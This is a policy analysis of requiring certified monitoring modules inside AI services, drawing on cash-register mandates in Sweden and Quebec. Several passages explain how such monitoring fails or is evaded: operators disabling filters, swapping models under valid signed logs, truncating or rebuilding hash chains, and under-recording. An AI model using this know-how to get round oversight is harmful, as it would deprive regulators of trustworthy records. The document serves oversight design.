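# Certified monitoring modules required inside AI services, judged by the record of cash-register mandates

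## What a mandated monitoring module is, and where one can fail

A mandated monitoring module is a component that a regulator requires inside a firm's system to record, count or block what happens there. The firm, called the operator in this report, runs both the system and the module, but runs the module on terms the regulator sets. The best-documented example is the fiscal device, which is a cash register, or a unit attached to one, that records each sale for the tax authority in a form the shopkeeper cannot alter undetected. Tax authorities in Latin America, Europe and Africa require these devices. The idea of putting similar modules inside AI services is much newer, but it raises the same obvious worry that the module is on the premises of the party it is supposed to monitor.

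### Three jobs in an AI service

A module could log events, recording who sent a request, when, to which model, and what came back. It could count usage, in practice by counting tokens, the units of text AI providers use to measure and bill their work. Or it could filter, inspecting requests or outputs and blocking those that break a policy. A log gives the regulator a history to read later and a count gives a number per request, but a filter need not leave any record.

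Providers already do all of this for their own reasons. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock and rated twenty ways of governing AI models once they are in use. All four vendors meter tokens on every request, tie requests to a customer account, and offer or apply output filtering. Ansari puts these functions in the most ready of four classes, so a mandate would require little new invention.

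These ratings, however, assume that the operator returns honest data and applies the filters it has declared. When Ansari drops that assumption, output filtering remains adequate against an operator with few resources but becomes inadequate against one of moderate capability, which can host the model independently and turn the filters off. Tax authorities need fiscal devices because they cannot count on shopkeepers to cooperate.

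One recent proposal combines logging with enforcement. The "legal interlock" in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is a plug-in for an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. For each event under its rules, the plug-in sends out the agent's identity, the rule and version it applied, the verdict, the time, and a short cryptographic fingerprint of the message. If the parties have agreed, the message itself is also recorded in encrypted form and can be opened only on set terms. The fingerprint then proves that a recording produced later is the right one. This separation of the log from the restricted recording is modeled on the rules for access to aircraft flight recorders.

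### Neither an audit nor a self-report

Outside auditors visit at intervals and examine whatever records exist. A monitoring module is present when an event happens, so it can create a record that auditors would otherwise never find. It supplements audits but doesn't replace them, because someone still has to read what it recorded.

The line between a module and a report that the firm writes itself is harder to draw, because both come from the firm's own systems. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, also draws on aviation, where the manufacturer seals a flight recorder and an independent investigator opens it, so nobody has to rely on the crew's account. A signed log that an AI agent's own software produces is closer to a logbook the crew keeps. It may be honest and careful, with valid signatures, but it comes from the same software whose conduct is in question.

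A mandated module is meant to be a sealed recorder, but in practice it is only partly independent of the operator. The regulator can control the design and the seal, while the operator still supplies the power, the connection and the data.

Requiring only "logs" would not guarantee a regulator a complete record, or one that reveals changes. Programmers write ordinary logs to help other programmers find faults, and each piece of code records what its author thought useful. Calling such a log a compliance record does not add those guarantees, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues.

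### One record, from the till to the inspector

A record has to pass through five stages before it is useful to a regulator, and different things go wrong at each. The system captures the event, stores the record, protects it, and sends it out or keeps it for inspection, and then someone checks it.

The first place a module can fail is capture. If a customer pays 25 for lunch and the waiter doesn't key the sale into the register, the sale never reaches the module, and the protected record is intact but incomplete. This is called under-recording. *Technology Tools to Tackle Tax Evasion and Tax Fraud* (2017), by the OECD, the research and policy body of mostly rich countries, treats unrecorded cash sales as the most basic kind of sales suppression. It also mentions sales rung up in a register's training mode, which exists so that new staff can practise.

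False input is closely related to under-recording. The sale is entered, but as 15 instead of its true amount, and no later safeguard corrects the error. *When Enforcement Goes Digital* (Waseem, 2025), an economist's review of digital tax enforcement, makes this point about the invoicing platforms that Shenzhen and Beijing are piloting on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to make past entries very hard to change. Even on these platforms, nothing guarantees that the first entry matches the real transaction. In an AI service, under-recording corresponds to a request that never passes through the logger, and false input corresponds to a token count that is already wrong when the module receives it.

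If sales are stored in the register's ordinary memory, the owner can alter them after closing time. Sales suppression software, which Quebec's sealed recorders were meant to stop, deletes sales or lowers the amounts while the register appears to work normally. The OECD advises storing each sale separately from the register's own records at the moment it happens. The separate storage can be a box attached to the register, a chip inside it or its receipt printer, or a remote server.

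### What protection consists of

The glossary in *Blockchain Technology Overview* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2019) defines a tamper-resistant process as one that makes altering data difficult, costly or both, and a tamper-evident process as one that makes alterations easy to detect. A welded steel box is tamper-resistant, while a paper seal that tears is tamper-evident but offers almost no resistance.

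When an untrustworthy party holds digital records, the second property is the more realistic one to ask for. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, the Rice University computer scientists Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop such a party from destroying or altering the records, and aim instead to make sure that somebody finds out.

A digital signature is a code made for a record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key issued the record and that it has not changed since. Some fiscal devices store a signature or control code and also print it on the receipt, so the customer has a copy that can be checked.

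The other tool is the hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record includes the fingerprint of the record before it. Suppose a café makes three sales, of 40, 25 and 60, for a total of 125. The module computes each fingerprint from the sale and the previous record's fingerprint. The fingerprints below are made up and far shorter than real ones.

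| Record | Sale | Fingerprint carried from the record before | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | none | a7 |
| 2 | 25 | a7 | 3f |
| 3 | 60 | 3f | c1 |

If the owner deletes the sale of 25, the sale of 60 still carries 3f, but the record before it now has the fingerprint a7. An inspector can see from the mismatch that a record between them is missing. Changing the 25 to a 5 would also show, because the altered record no longer produces 3f.

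Suppose instead that the waiter never entered the 25. The module records 40 with the fingerprint a7, then 60 carrying a7. Every link and signature is valid, but the total is 100 and a fifth of the day's sales is missing. No cryptographic check of this record can reveal the omission, so the inspector needs evidence from outside the module to find the missing lunch.

The chain itself has two further gaps. If the owner removes only the last sale, the 60, the remaining sales (40 and 25) still form a valid chain. An owner who controls the recording software and its signing key can also build a new chain with any sales in it. Sealing the key inside the module prevents this second problem for as long as the seal holds. It helps with both problems if someone else already has a copy of the latest fingerprint, so Crosby and Wallach have the parties who submit events pass each new signed fingerprint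 to outside auditors at once.

A different failure, and probably a worse one for AI services, occurs when the operator replaces the module or switches it off. Sokolov describes an operator's system in which someone has swapped the approved model for another, or disabled a safety filter, while the action log keeps producing well-formed and correctly signed records. The signature shows which key signed a record, but not which software was running at the time. The main proposed solution is remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software on it, which shifts trust to the hardware's maker and whoever appraises the statement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes monitoring built into hardware as potentially more trustworthy than software monitoring or self-reporting, but adds that a well-resourced attacker might still compromise some of it.

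Who sets up the protection also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks the developers of AI agents to build the logging and the firms that deploy the agents to configure its tamper-evidence. This is sensible engineering advice, but a mandate designed this way would leave the operator in control of the tamper-evidence.

### Sending, keeping and checking

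Some fiscal devices store their records until an inspector visits. Others send them to the tax authority, either as each sale happens or in batches. Once the authority has a copy, altering the one in the shop achieves little. The authority may also notice if a module stops sending records.

When a device stops reporting, though, the cause is unclear. The café may be shut, the mobile network may be down, or somebody may have unplugged the device. Where connections are poor, the OECD reasonably recommends devices that store records and upload them periodically, but this means the authority can learn very little from a gap of several hours.

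Someone also has to audit the log. By Crosby and Wallach's definition, a log is not tamper-evident if the operator knows that nobody will audit an event, because tampering with that event would go undiscovered. A hash chain alone therefore does not make a log tamper-evident.

Larger logs are harder to check. By Crosby and Wallach's figures, proving that one randomly chosen event is present in a log of 80 million could take an 800-megabyte trace with a classic hash chain. They arranged the fingerprints in a tree instead of a line, which reduced the proof to 3 kilobytes and made it practical for an inspector to spot-check even a very large log. The tree does not help detect events that were never logged.

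The tax evidence on this last stage is discouraging. In a review of fiscal devices in East Africa, Waseem lists as a common problem that officials rarely compared the devices' data with the tax returns. In *How to Implement Electronic Fiscal Reporting (Fiscalization)*, International Monetary Fund guidance for tax administrations, Pires, Howlin and van Brunschot (2023) warn that just collecting and storing digital records is unlikely to change behaviour for long. Committed evaders respond once they see the authority act on the data.

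Even a diligent authority can face more mismatches than it can investigate. Waseem cites a study from Uganda, where firms report individual transactions electronically, that compared what sellers and buyers reported about the same trade in the same month. The values differed in 79% of cases, often because of simple mistakes. An inspector who starts from these mismatches will spend most of the time on bookkeeping errors.

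Certification covers only part of this route. It is a finding by an authorised body that a component meets a published technical standard. According to the OECD, certifying cash registers is supposed to ensure that models on the market have the functions the law requires and lack those that make it easy to suppress sales. A laboratory can test storage, signatures and the format of transmissions before the device is sold, but not whether a waiter will use it or a tax office will open the file.

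### Why cash registers are the comparison

Many industries have compulsory recorders, but fiscal devices are an unusually good comparison for AI monitoring modules because each one sits inside the system of a party that can profit from a false record. A restaurant owner who hides a sale keeps the tax on it, whereas airlines mostly want to know why a plane crashed.

Economists can also measure the effects of fiscal devices, because many governments have introduced them, at different times and in different ways. Waseem reviews studies of digital tax reporting, which includes electronic invoicing as well as fiscal devices, and finds revenue gains of 5% to 48%, with most estimates towards the low end. Waseem describes the evidence on fiscal devices alone as mixed, and quotes an earlier IMF study's conclusion that they are "not a silver bullet." Governments tend to report better results. The figures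 in the OECD's report come largely from tax authorities' accounts of their own programmes, and several are simple before-and-after comparisons or projections, so they deserve less weight than studies with a comparison group.

The comparison with cash registers is weaker in some places, especially on outside evidence. A sale leaves traces that the seller does not control. Pires and colleagues list purchase invoices, stock records, transport documents, payments, data from banks and card companies, and customers' receipts. A café that reports sales of 100 but buys ingredients for 125 would have to explain the difference.

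Computation leaves much less evidence behind. Nuclear inspectors can tell power-station fuel from weapons material by its enrichment, whereas inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace separating permitted computations from prohibited ones, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. That somewhat overstates the problem for usage counts, because each request has a customer who receives a token count and pays a bill. It seems about right for filters, because someone who asked for a forbidden answer and got it has no reason to complain. This resembles collusion between buyer and seller to evade tax, which Waseem singles out as a kind of evasion that automatic cross-checking does not catch.

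Filtering has no close counterpart in fiscal devices. A fiscal device records the amount of a sale, which is either right or wrong. Whether an output breaks a policy is a matter of judgement, so a certifier would have to set an acceptable error rate for the filter.

AI providers are easier to regulate than the businesses covered by cash-register mandates because they are few and large. Fiscal devices mostly go to retailers, restaurants and hotels, many of them small, and the burden of digital reporting falls hardest on the smallest firms. In a Pakistani survey that Waseem reports, the cost of preparing and filing VAT returns, most of it due to transaction-level reporting, exceeded the entire VAT payment for the smallest firms but was under 20% of it for the largest. Ansari describes four main AI vendors supplying thousands of downstream developers. A regulator could station staff at all four,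 whereas no tax office could do so at every café.

A café typically buys its cash register from another company and has little idea how it works. An AI provider, however, writes much of the software around the module and employs people who understand it better than the inspector does. When someone runs a downloadable model on their own machine, there is no provider in between, and so no service to put the module in. The closest equivalent in tax is a trader who never registered for tax.

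## Sweden: certified control units for cash registers

Since 1 January 2010, anyone in Sweden who sells goods or services for cash or by card has had to enter every sale in a certified cash register, offer the customer a receipt, and tell the tax agency, Skatteverket, which registers the business has. The rule does not cover sales by invoice. It was meant to protect honest firms from competitors who hid their takings. Before the rule, manufacturers struggled to compete if their equipment did not make cheating easier, according to Skatteverket's evaluation of its own mandate, *Krav på kassaregister* (2013). Demand for cheating functions has since almost disappeared.

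### A certified unit on an uncertified register

The government had proposed that an accredited body should test whole cash registers. The law allowed other solutions, and the tax agency split the job in two. The manufacturer declares that each version of the register complies, and an independent body certifies only the control unit, a device connected to the register. Sweden's accreditation authority, Swedac, decides who may certify the units. Germany likewise certifies a signing module instead of the whole register.

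According to Skatteverket's guide for firms, *Hur går en tillsyn eller ett kontrollbesök till?*, the control unit generates a control code for each receipt and sends it to the register, which prints it on its paper roll or stores it in an electronic journal. Some registers also print the code on the customer's receipt. An inspector who decrypts the code can read the amount of the sale and compare it with the receipt. If the code won't decrypt, something is wrong. The inspector can also copy the unit's data onto a memory card through a sealed port and check it against the register's records. These checks can catch edits made after a sale is recorded, but not under-recording.

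The split appeals to a regulator because manufacturers can keep updating the register while the certified part stays the same. This would matter even more in an AI service, where the surrounding software changes constantly. But the regulator must rely on the manufacturer's declaration for everything outside the unit. In 2012 the tax agency, Skatteverket, found that some registers declared compliant did not show all the sales entered in them and that others produced defective daily sales reports. It removed some models from its public list. In principle, the penalty for using a non-compliant register fell on the shop, which had bought it in good faith, although Skatteverket describes its practice in such cases as generous.

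Later rules relaxed the requirement for a physical box. A regulation from Skatteverket (2020) requires every register system to include either a control unit or a "control system".

### Who needs one, and what it costs

By 2019, 94,965 Swedish firms had notified the tax agency of 182,940 registers and 161,288 control units, according to *Införandet av krav på kassaregister och Skatteverkets kassaregisterbesök* (Angelov and Bolin, 2022), a study from the agency's analysis department. Hotels and restaurants had a third of the registers, and retailers and other traders had somewhat less than a third.

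The law exempts firms with negligible cash sales, taxis, distance and home sellers, lotteries and betting, public transport tickets, and vending and gaming machines. Taxis already had their own taximeter rules. Market stalls were also exempt at first, but parliament ended that exemption from January 2014.

A firm can also apply for an individual exemption, either for technical reasons or because it has good internal control over its cash sales. The government expected mainly large firms to qualify on the second ground. In 2012 nearly 80% of pharmacy businesses and 31% of food shops had individual exemptions. A large AI provider with careful internal accounting could make the same argument, but internal controls mostly protect a company from its own staff, so they are less reassuring when the company as a whole gains from a false record.

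The equipment was not very expensive. In the agency's 2012 survey, the median firm had spent 16,000 kronor on it, and half of the firms had needed five hours or less to get it working. The fee for a first breach, originally 10,000 kronor and now 12,500, is less than the median firm spent on the equipment, but it doubles if the firm commits another breach within a year.

### A rise in reported sales that faded

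*Effects of electronic cash registers on reported revenue* (Engström, Hagen, Khoshghadam and Schneider, 2025) uses tax agency data to compare firms' revenues before and after the registers arrived, adjusting for the season and other influences. The firms were in several sectors, particularly cash-heavy ones such as restaurants and hairdressing. Reported turnover rose by about 4% in the first months. It fell back to its earlier level within a few months, according to *Cash register law crashed*, an announcement from Jönköping University, where three of the four economists work.

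Engström had made a similar estimate for the agency's 2013 evaluation, which sets out the method in more detail. Swedish firms notified the agency of their registers in different months, so Engström could follow each firm month by month and separate the effect of getting a register from that of the 2010 economic recovery, which raised sales everywhere.

A small firm that expects to outgrow the exemption for negligible sales will buy a register because it is growing, which could make the register appear to cause the growth. Engström therefore kept only firms that had reported sales in each of the twelve months before and after notification. Among the 19,781 remaining firms that filed VAT returns monthly, reported turnover rose by 5.2%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. Engström also checked the estimate using only firms that notified between May and July 2010. The agency had accepted proof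 that a firm had ordered a register until the end of June, and firms rushed to notify as stricter enforcement approached. These firms were probably responding to the law and not to their own growth, and the estimate for them was similar.

The rise varied a lot between trades:

| Trade | Immediate rise in reported turnover |
|---|---|
| Restaurants | 4.1% |
| Hairdressers and similar services | 3.3% |
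| Other retail and repairs | 2.1% |
| Other services | 9.5% |
| Food shops | 1.5%, not distinguishable from zero |

Somewhat surprisingly, restaurants and hairdressers, the trades that most worried the government, were not at the top. Skatteverket suggests that years of special attention, including a duty to keep staff logs, had already reduced evasion in those trades.

The 2013 and 2025 estimates should not count as independent confirmations, because Engström worked on both and both concern the same reform. They differ on whether the effect lasted. In 2013 the agency judged that a rise of at least 1% in reported turnover would persist, worth about 3 billion kronor a year in tax. It based that judgement on a graph because the formal analysis was inconclusive. The 2025 finding that turnover returned to its old level leaves little support for the 3 billion figure.

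### Why it might have faded

Hagen, one of the four economists, thinks firms adapted to the new technology and found other ways to under-report. If so, the initial 4% was real income that firms had been hiding, and they later hid about the same amount again. Hagen adds that the unannounced inspections around the introduction, over 53,000 in 2010 alone, may have contributed to the initial rise.

The other explanation for the temporary rise in reported turnover is a price increase. Suppose a salon sells 100 haircuts a month at 400 kronor and reports 40,000 kronor. It raises the price to 416 to cover the cost of the register. At first all its customers stay, and it reports 41,600 kronor, which is 4% more. Then four customers leave for somewhere cheaper, and it reports 39,936 kronor, almost the same as at the start. Its reported turnover has risen and fallen back without any change in how much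 it hides.

In the agency's version of this argument, prices rise mainly because firms now pay tax on sales they used to hide. Firms then permanently report some of the income they once hid, but less than one would infer from the first months. Angelov and Bolin note that Engström's analysis could not distinguish the price effect from firms hiding income again.

Firms that hide sales often use the money to pay staff off the books, so a real fall in hidden sales might also raise declared wages. Engström found no such rise, but the test covered fewer than 10,000 firms and excluded most hairdressers, and a firm could declare more sales without declaring more staff. The agency also considered whether the new registers had just helped firms catch up on late bookkeeping. It thought this could explain very little, because the law already required firms to book cash sales by the next working day.

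Adaptation has the most direct support of these explanations, because inspectors kept finding the kinds of cheating it would require.

### What the inspectors found

The tax agency makes two kinds of visit, usually without warning. On a supervision visit, officials check that the firm has a register and that it meets the technical requirements, but not whether staff enter the sales. They check that on a control visit, when they may count customers, make test purchases, check receipts and count the money in the till. They have to identify themselves only for the till count, and they do not need to suspect the firm of anything.

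In 2010 the agency made 50,353 supervision visits and only 3,100 control visits, so in the first year it was mostly checking that the equipment was there. By 2012 control visits had become slightly more common than supervision visits.

The most useful inspection figures come from late 2012, when the agency checked about 900 randomly chosen firms that had registers. Officials counted customers, made test purchases, or did both. About 12% of the firms left at least one observed purchase unregistered, and about 9% of all observed purchases went unregistered. The share was 14% at hairdressers, 9% in restaurants and 7% elsewhere.

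The 12% figure is probably too low, because a shop that leaves out one sale in ten will pass a single test purchase nine times out of ten. The check also covers only 2012, so it cannot show whether under-recording had become more or less common since the mandate began. It does show a lot of under-recording in shops with certified control units.

Inspectors also came across false input, such as staff entering a cheaper item than the one they sold, and tills with a suspicious number of "corrections". The officials who coordinated the audits reported that some kinds of evasion they used to find easily had vanished from restaurants. The average extra tax after a restaurant audit was 15% lower than before the reform, though this difference was not quite statistically significant, and the agency had chosen the audited firms because it suspected them. Still, the pattern fits the design of the control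 unit, which made it harder to alter recorded sales. The cheating that remained took place before or during entry.

This also changed what it takes to prove a crime. A manipulated register used to be evidence in itself, and the agency included it in its report to prosecutors. When the register is intact, officials often have to document several control visits before they can report the owner.

The number of penalties is a poor measure of hidden income. The rise from about 500 fees in 2010 to 2,900 in 2012 does not show that cheating rose as sharply, because in 2010 the agency was still lenient with firms waiting for their registers to arrive. Most of the fees it charged that year were for not having a register. A firm can also incur a fee for reporting a register late, failing to offer a receipt or storing its journal incorrectly, all of which an honest but disorganised owner could do. An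 unregistered test purchase is much stronger evidence, because the official knows that the sale took place.

Skaraborgsnyheter, a local news outlet, reports one campaign in which the two can be partly separated. The agency visited 112 small food shops and charged fees to nearly four in ten of them, mostly because its test purchases never appeared in the register. That share is far above the 12% in the random check, but the campaign targeted a particular group of shops, so its result can't be applied to Swedish retailers in general.

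### The tax agency's own study of 2022

Angelov and Bolin tested the mandate's effect by comparing industries. If registers make firms report more, reported growth in 2010 should have been faster in industries with many registers than in those with few. They sorted 719 industries into four groups by the share of turnover that came from firms with registers, which was under 2% in the lowest group and 47% or more in the highest.

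They found no sign of faster growth in the industries with many registers. The group with the fewest registers grew most between 2009 and 2010, and the group with the most had the second-smallest growth. The government considered restaurants, hairdressers and taxis all prone to hidden income, but taxis were exempt. Even so, restaurants and hairdressers did not clearly grow faster than taxis.

Angelov and Bolin call this a description, not an estimate of the mandate's effect. Almost every industry contained some firms with registers, so there was no clean comparison group. Because the agency had deleted its early records under data-protection rules, they had to sort the industries by which firms had registers in 2013 to 2019. The financial crisis had also hit the groups differently before the mandate began. The results also depended on a handful of very large firms. With every firm included,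 average turnover grew by 924,000 kronor more in the half of industries with the most registers, but without the extreme values the difference was close to zero.

The study could easily have missed an effect of the size that Engström and colleagues found. If firms with registers account for half of an industry's turnover and report 4% more for three months, the industry's turnover for the year rises by only 0.5%, which would be very hard to see during a recovery from a financial crisis. The two studies are therefore compatible, although neither gives much reason to believe in a large, lasting gain.

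In the second half of the study, Angelov and Bolin tracked reported turnover before and after an inspection at 9,422 firms that filed VAT returns monthly and were inspected exactly once between 2013 and 2019. Reported turnover was about 30,000 kronor higher in the month of the inspection than it would otherwise have been, and about 12,000 kronor higher a month later. The estimates were negative from the third month to the tenth, as if the inspection had made firms report less.

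The bomb-crater effect is a plausible explanation for this. Soldiers are said to shelter in fresh craters because they believe no shell will hit the same place twice, and a shopkeeper who has just been inspected may likewise not expect another inspection soon. Laboratory experiments on tax compliance have produced this behaviour.

But officials did not choose the firms or the timing of the visits at random, which weakens the result considerably. Average turnover among the visited firms fell from over 500,000 kronor a month to under 200,000 during the year before the visit. Officials probably pick firms partly because their reported sales are dropping. Some of those firms will really be failing, and their sales would have kept dropping without a visit. The estimate would then wrongly include that decline as an effect of the visit. Angelov and Bolin looked for similar unvisited firms to compare,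 but could not find any whose turnover had fallen in the same way.

The immediate rise is easier to believe, because officials have no reason to time a visit for the month in which a firm recovers, and the owner doesn't know they are coming. To measure the long-run effect of visits, an authority would have to assign them at random, which is why the inspection experiment in Tanzania is valuable.

In an appendix, the agency accepted that the visits seemed to have a negative effect on the firms visited, but maintained that the reform as a whole had worked well. It argued that visits could still deter other firms, as long as there were enough visits and people knew about them. It also said that hidden income was indisputably still a considerable problem in the trades concerned.

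### The request to start again

By 2026 Skatteverket was less confident. On 16 March it asked for a full review of the rules, either within the Ministry of Finance or by a government inquiry. In the request, *Utredning om en översyn av reglerna om kassaregister* (2026), the agency says it is unclear whether the register requirement and the inspections have reduced tax evasion, and cites the 2022 study.

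Its main reason is that fewer people pay in cash. In 2010, 39% of Swedes in a central bank survey had used cash for their latest purchase in a shop, and by 2023 only 10% had. Electronic payments mostly leave a trail outside the shop, which weakens the case for requiring a recorder inside it. But the agency does not think the trail is good enough yet, because many payment companies are based abroad and it cannot efficiently find all the digital transactions with its present tools.

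The typical register has also changed. In 2010 it was a machine with pre-programmed keys and very little memory. Now it is often software on the manufacturer's server, which the shop runs from a tablet or phone, and customers may order and pay through a website instead of at a till. It has become difficult to define what counts as a register, or which registers are "in" a business. EU law also prevents Sweden from simply requiring firms to keep the data in the country. A regulator that wanted to require a module inside an AI service would face these problems from the start.

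The agency also complains about its own regulations on registers. It has issued eight sets, which firms find complicated and impenetrable, and it concluded that it could not simplify them enough without changes to the law. The government had asked it in 2024 to look for ways to reduce the burden on business.

The mandate's formal coverage has continued to grow while enforcement has shrunk. In 2024 there were 226,393 notified registers in 103,680 firms, but the agency made only 1,222 control visits and 647 supervision visits. Even if each visit was to a different firm, fewer than 2% of firms were visited that year, compared with 13% in 2013. The agency wants the review to consider alternatives to a certified system and to work out how to design a power to make unannounced visits.

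## Quebec: sealed sales recorders in restaurants

Quebec applied its mandate only to the restaurant trade, which it inspected heavily. From 1 November 2011, restaurants had to produce customers' bills with a sales recording module, a sealed microcomputer developed by the provincial tax agency, Revenu Québec. The agency reported large gains, and two economists later used tax records to study how restaurants responded. Between 2023 and 2025, Quebec replaced the module with certified software. Amounts in this section are in Canadian dollars.

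### Software that erased sales

With sales suppression software, a restaurant might serve 100 lunches, give every customer a receipt, and end the day with a register that shows 85 and keeps no trace of the rest. An auditor who compares the tax return with the register will find they match. Customers paid sales tax on all 100 lunches, so the owner keeps the tax on the missing 15 as well as the income from them. The Canada Revenue Agency (2012), the federal tax authority, described cases like this in a warning to businesses.

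Restaurants mostly got sales-suppression software from the trade that sold them their registers. *Electronic Tax Fraud* (Ainsworth and Akioka, 2009) describes salespeople demonstrating it and help desks supporting it. One Quebec developer sold register software and also made the program that defeated it. Buying from a local supplier was risky because tax authorities could trace its customers. Revenu Québec followed the Quebec developer's customer list to seven franchises of a restaurant chain and two bars, and Dutch officials traced another program to about 1,200 businesses in the same way. Foreign suppliers are harder to reach, and the OECD reports that some now offer sales suppression as an online service.

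Revenu Québec had known about the problem since 1996, according to its presentation of the project, *Facturation obligatoire dans le secteur de la restauration* (2013). By Ainsworth and Akioka's count, Quebec prosecuted over 275 cases in ten years. The agency also tried to measure how common the fraud was. Inspectors found the software in 41 of 70 systems on one distributor's customer list, but the distributor was a known supplier of it, so the share is weak evidence about restaurants in general. Inspectors then checked a random sample and found that 16% of all sales went unreported. The agency released only the conclusions of this work, so the 16% is hard to check.

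Quebec first responded with new laws, better detection tools and more audits, but evasion remained high. The federal government banned the software later, in January 2014. Under the rules in the Canada Revenue Agency's *Budget 2013*, a business that uses, possesses or acquires it faces a penalty of $5,000 the first time and $50,000 after that. The penalties are twice as high for anyone who makes or supplies it. Criminal courts can impose a fine of up to $1 million, up to five years in prison, or both. Anyone except a user can avoid the administrative penalties by proving reasonable care, which protects a shop that unknowingly bought a register containing the software. Boyer and d'Astous (2020), in *Tax Compliance and Firm Response to Electronic Sales Recording*, count 20 US states with laws against the software, none of which had introduced a technical countermeasure.

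Banning suppliers of cheating software is useful with restaurants because most can't write it themselves. A similar ban would achieve much less with AI providers, which could write their own.

### How the module, the bill and the inspector worked together

The module sat between the register and the receipt printer. When staff printed a bill, the module stored the sale in protected memory, added a bar code and a digital signature, and passed the bill to the printer. It therefore had a copy of the sale before anyone could alter the register's record. Every month, the restaurant had to send the agency a sales summary that the module produced.

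Boyer and d'Astous describe the modules as connected to the tax authority over the internet. Revenu Québec's *Analyse d'impact réglementaire* (2024), an assessment of the module's replacement, describes them as having no internet connection. The agency maintained the software, so its account is more reliable. Between inspections, therefore, the agency usually had monthly summaries rather than a live record of each sale.

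A seal on the module showed whether anyone had opened it. It was an offence to have an unsealed module, to open one without authorisation, or to fail to report a broken seal. Revenu Québec warned restaurants of fines from $300 to $100,000 for such offences, in some cases with up to six months in prison. Restaurants also had to mark any reprinted bill as a copy, because an unmarked reprint would carry the same valid signature as the original.

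The signature was useful only if somebody outside the restaurant saw it. In September 2010, more than a year before the deadline for the modules, the government made restaurants give every customer an itemised bill. The finance minister told the public to "Ask for the bill!", according to Revenu Québec's *Mandatory billing in the restaurant sector* (2010). The agency also opened a telephone line for reporting restaurants, and had received 2,518 reports by the end of October 2012.

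Inspectors made two kinds of visit. On a short one, they checked that customers were getting bills and scanned the bar codes with a hand-held reader, which verified the signatures and sent the contents to the agency. On a full inspection, they examined the seals and the module's software, looked for equipment that could reproduce bills, and copied the stored data. The agency's software then checked that every bill the agency had already collected was still in the module and unchanged. If a bill scanned in March was missing in June, this proved that a recorded sale had disappeared.

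Uniform records also made inspections much cheaper. CREDAF's *Dossier RESTO* (2016), from an association of French-speaking tax administrations, reports that the cost of one inspection fell from $4,400 to $190 and its length from 70 hours to three. With twice the staff, the agency went from 120 inspections a year to 8,000. A three-hour check can't replace everything in a 70-hour audit, so the saving per inspection overstates the gain. But 8,000 visits a year to about 19,000 restaurants is enough to reach each one every two or three years, far more often than Sweden's tax agency now visits.

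### What the official totals measure

Revenu Québec has published several large figures for the mandate, and they measure different things. Its *Tax Evasion in the Restaurant Sector* gives the estimates of earlier losses and the latest total, and *A $160 million increase in self-assessed revenues* (2013), also from the agency, gives the first-year gain. The agency's project presentation gives the figure for the following year, and the OECD gives the total to 2016.

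| Amount | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $420 million a year | Before the mandate | Estimated tax losses in restaurants |
| $76 million a year | Before the mandate | Estimated tax losses in bars, which joined in 2016 |
| $160 million | First year | Increase in the revenue that restaurants declared themselves |
| $252.5 million | 2012–13 | Revenue the agency counts as recovered |
| $1.2 billion | To March 2016 | Running total of recovered revenue |
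| Over $2.5 billion | Since the measures began | Running total, including bars |

The $160 million "recovered" was additional tax that restaurants declared on their own returns, not back taxes from restaurants that the agency had caught. To attribute it to the mandate, the agency has to assume what restaurants would have declared without it.

The module was also only one of several changes. Within about a year, the government made bills compulsory, ran a publicity campaign, installed the modules and increased the inspection budget by $10.5 million a year. The provincial sales tax rate also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5% in January 2011 and again a year later. After the first increase, a restaurant with $500,000 in taxable sales would have charged $5,000 more tax on the same reported sales. The agency's announcement doesn't state whether the $160 million is adjusted for this or for ordinary growth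 in the trade.

The agency's claim about value for money also appears to leave out the subsidies for restaurants' equipment. In Global News' *New tax data collection initiative nets extra $160 million for Revenu Quebec*, a spokesperson said the programme cost $34 million and returned ten dollars for every dollar invested. But the minister's 2010 budget was $117.5 million, including $83.1 million for the subsidies. On the full budget, the first-year gain was about $1.36 per dollar, which is still a good return if the mandate caused the gain.

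### The effect on sales and wages

Boyer and d'Astous, of the business school HEC Montréal, provide much better evidence of the policy's effect. Only Quebec introduced it, so they could compare 18,663 restaurants there with 33,147 in the rest of eastern Canada, using tax records from 2004 to 2015. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change outside Quebec from the change inside it. If average reported sales rose by $50,000 in Quebec and $13,000 elsewhere, they would attribute the $37,000 difference to the policy. This assumes that sales in both places would have moved in parallel without the policy, as they had before it, within statistical error.

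Reported sales rose by an estimated $37,000 or so a year per restaurant, or 5.7%. Reported costs rose by almost as much, with wages up about $17,000, or 5.9%, and other expenses up about $16,000. The average restaurant also reported two more employees. Taxable profit hardly changed, so the government gained very little corporate income tax.

The most plausible explanation is that restaurants had been using hidden sales to pay some staff in cash. Suppose an owner hides $1,000 in sales and pays a cook $400 of it off the books. Once the $1,000 is on record, the owner has a reason to declare the $400 too, because wages reduce taxable profit. The cook then pays income tax and social contributions, but also gains access to unemployment insurance and a public pension. The rise in other expenses suggests that restaurants had also been leaving some purchases off their books, to keep their declared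 costs in line with their declared sales.

Boyer and d'Astous found no effect on firms with several restaurants, and none on the sales of the largest tenth. Keeping false books is harder when many employees have to cooperate. AI providers are large too, but a few engineers could change what a provider's software records, so size would probably be less of a safeguard.

Unlike in Sweden, the rise in sales seems to have lasted, and wages rose with it. The Quebec estimate covers 2012 to 2015, so a brief jump at the start is unlikely to explain it. Quebec's frequent inspections and its use of customers' bills may account for the difference, though the two mandates differed in too many other ways to be sure.

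Even so, the rise was much smaller than the agency's estimate of evasion would imply. If restaurants were reporting only 84 of every 100 dollars in sales, full reporting would have raised the total by 19%, more than three times the measured rise. The two percentages aren't exactly comparable, but either the agency's 16% estimate was too high or a lot of sales stayed hidden.

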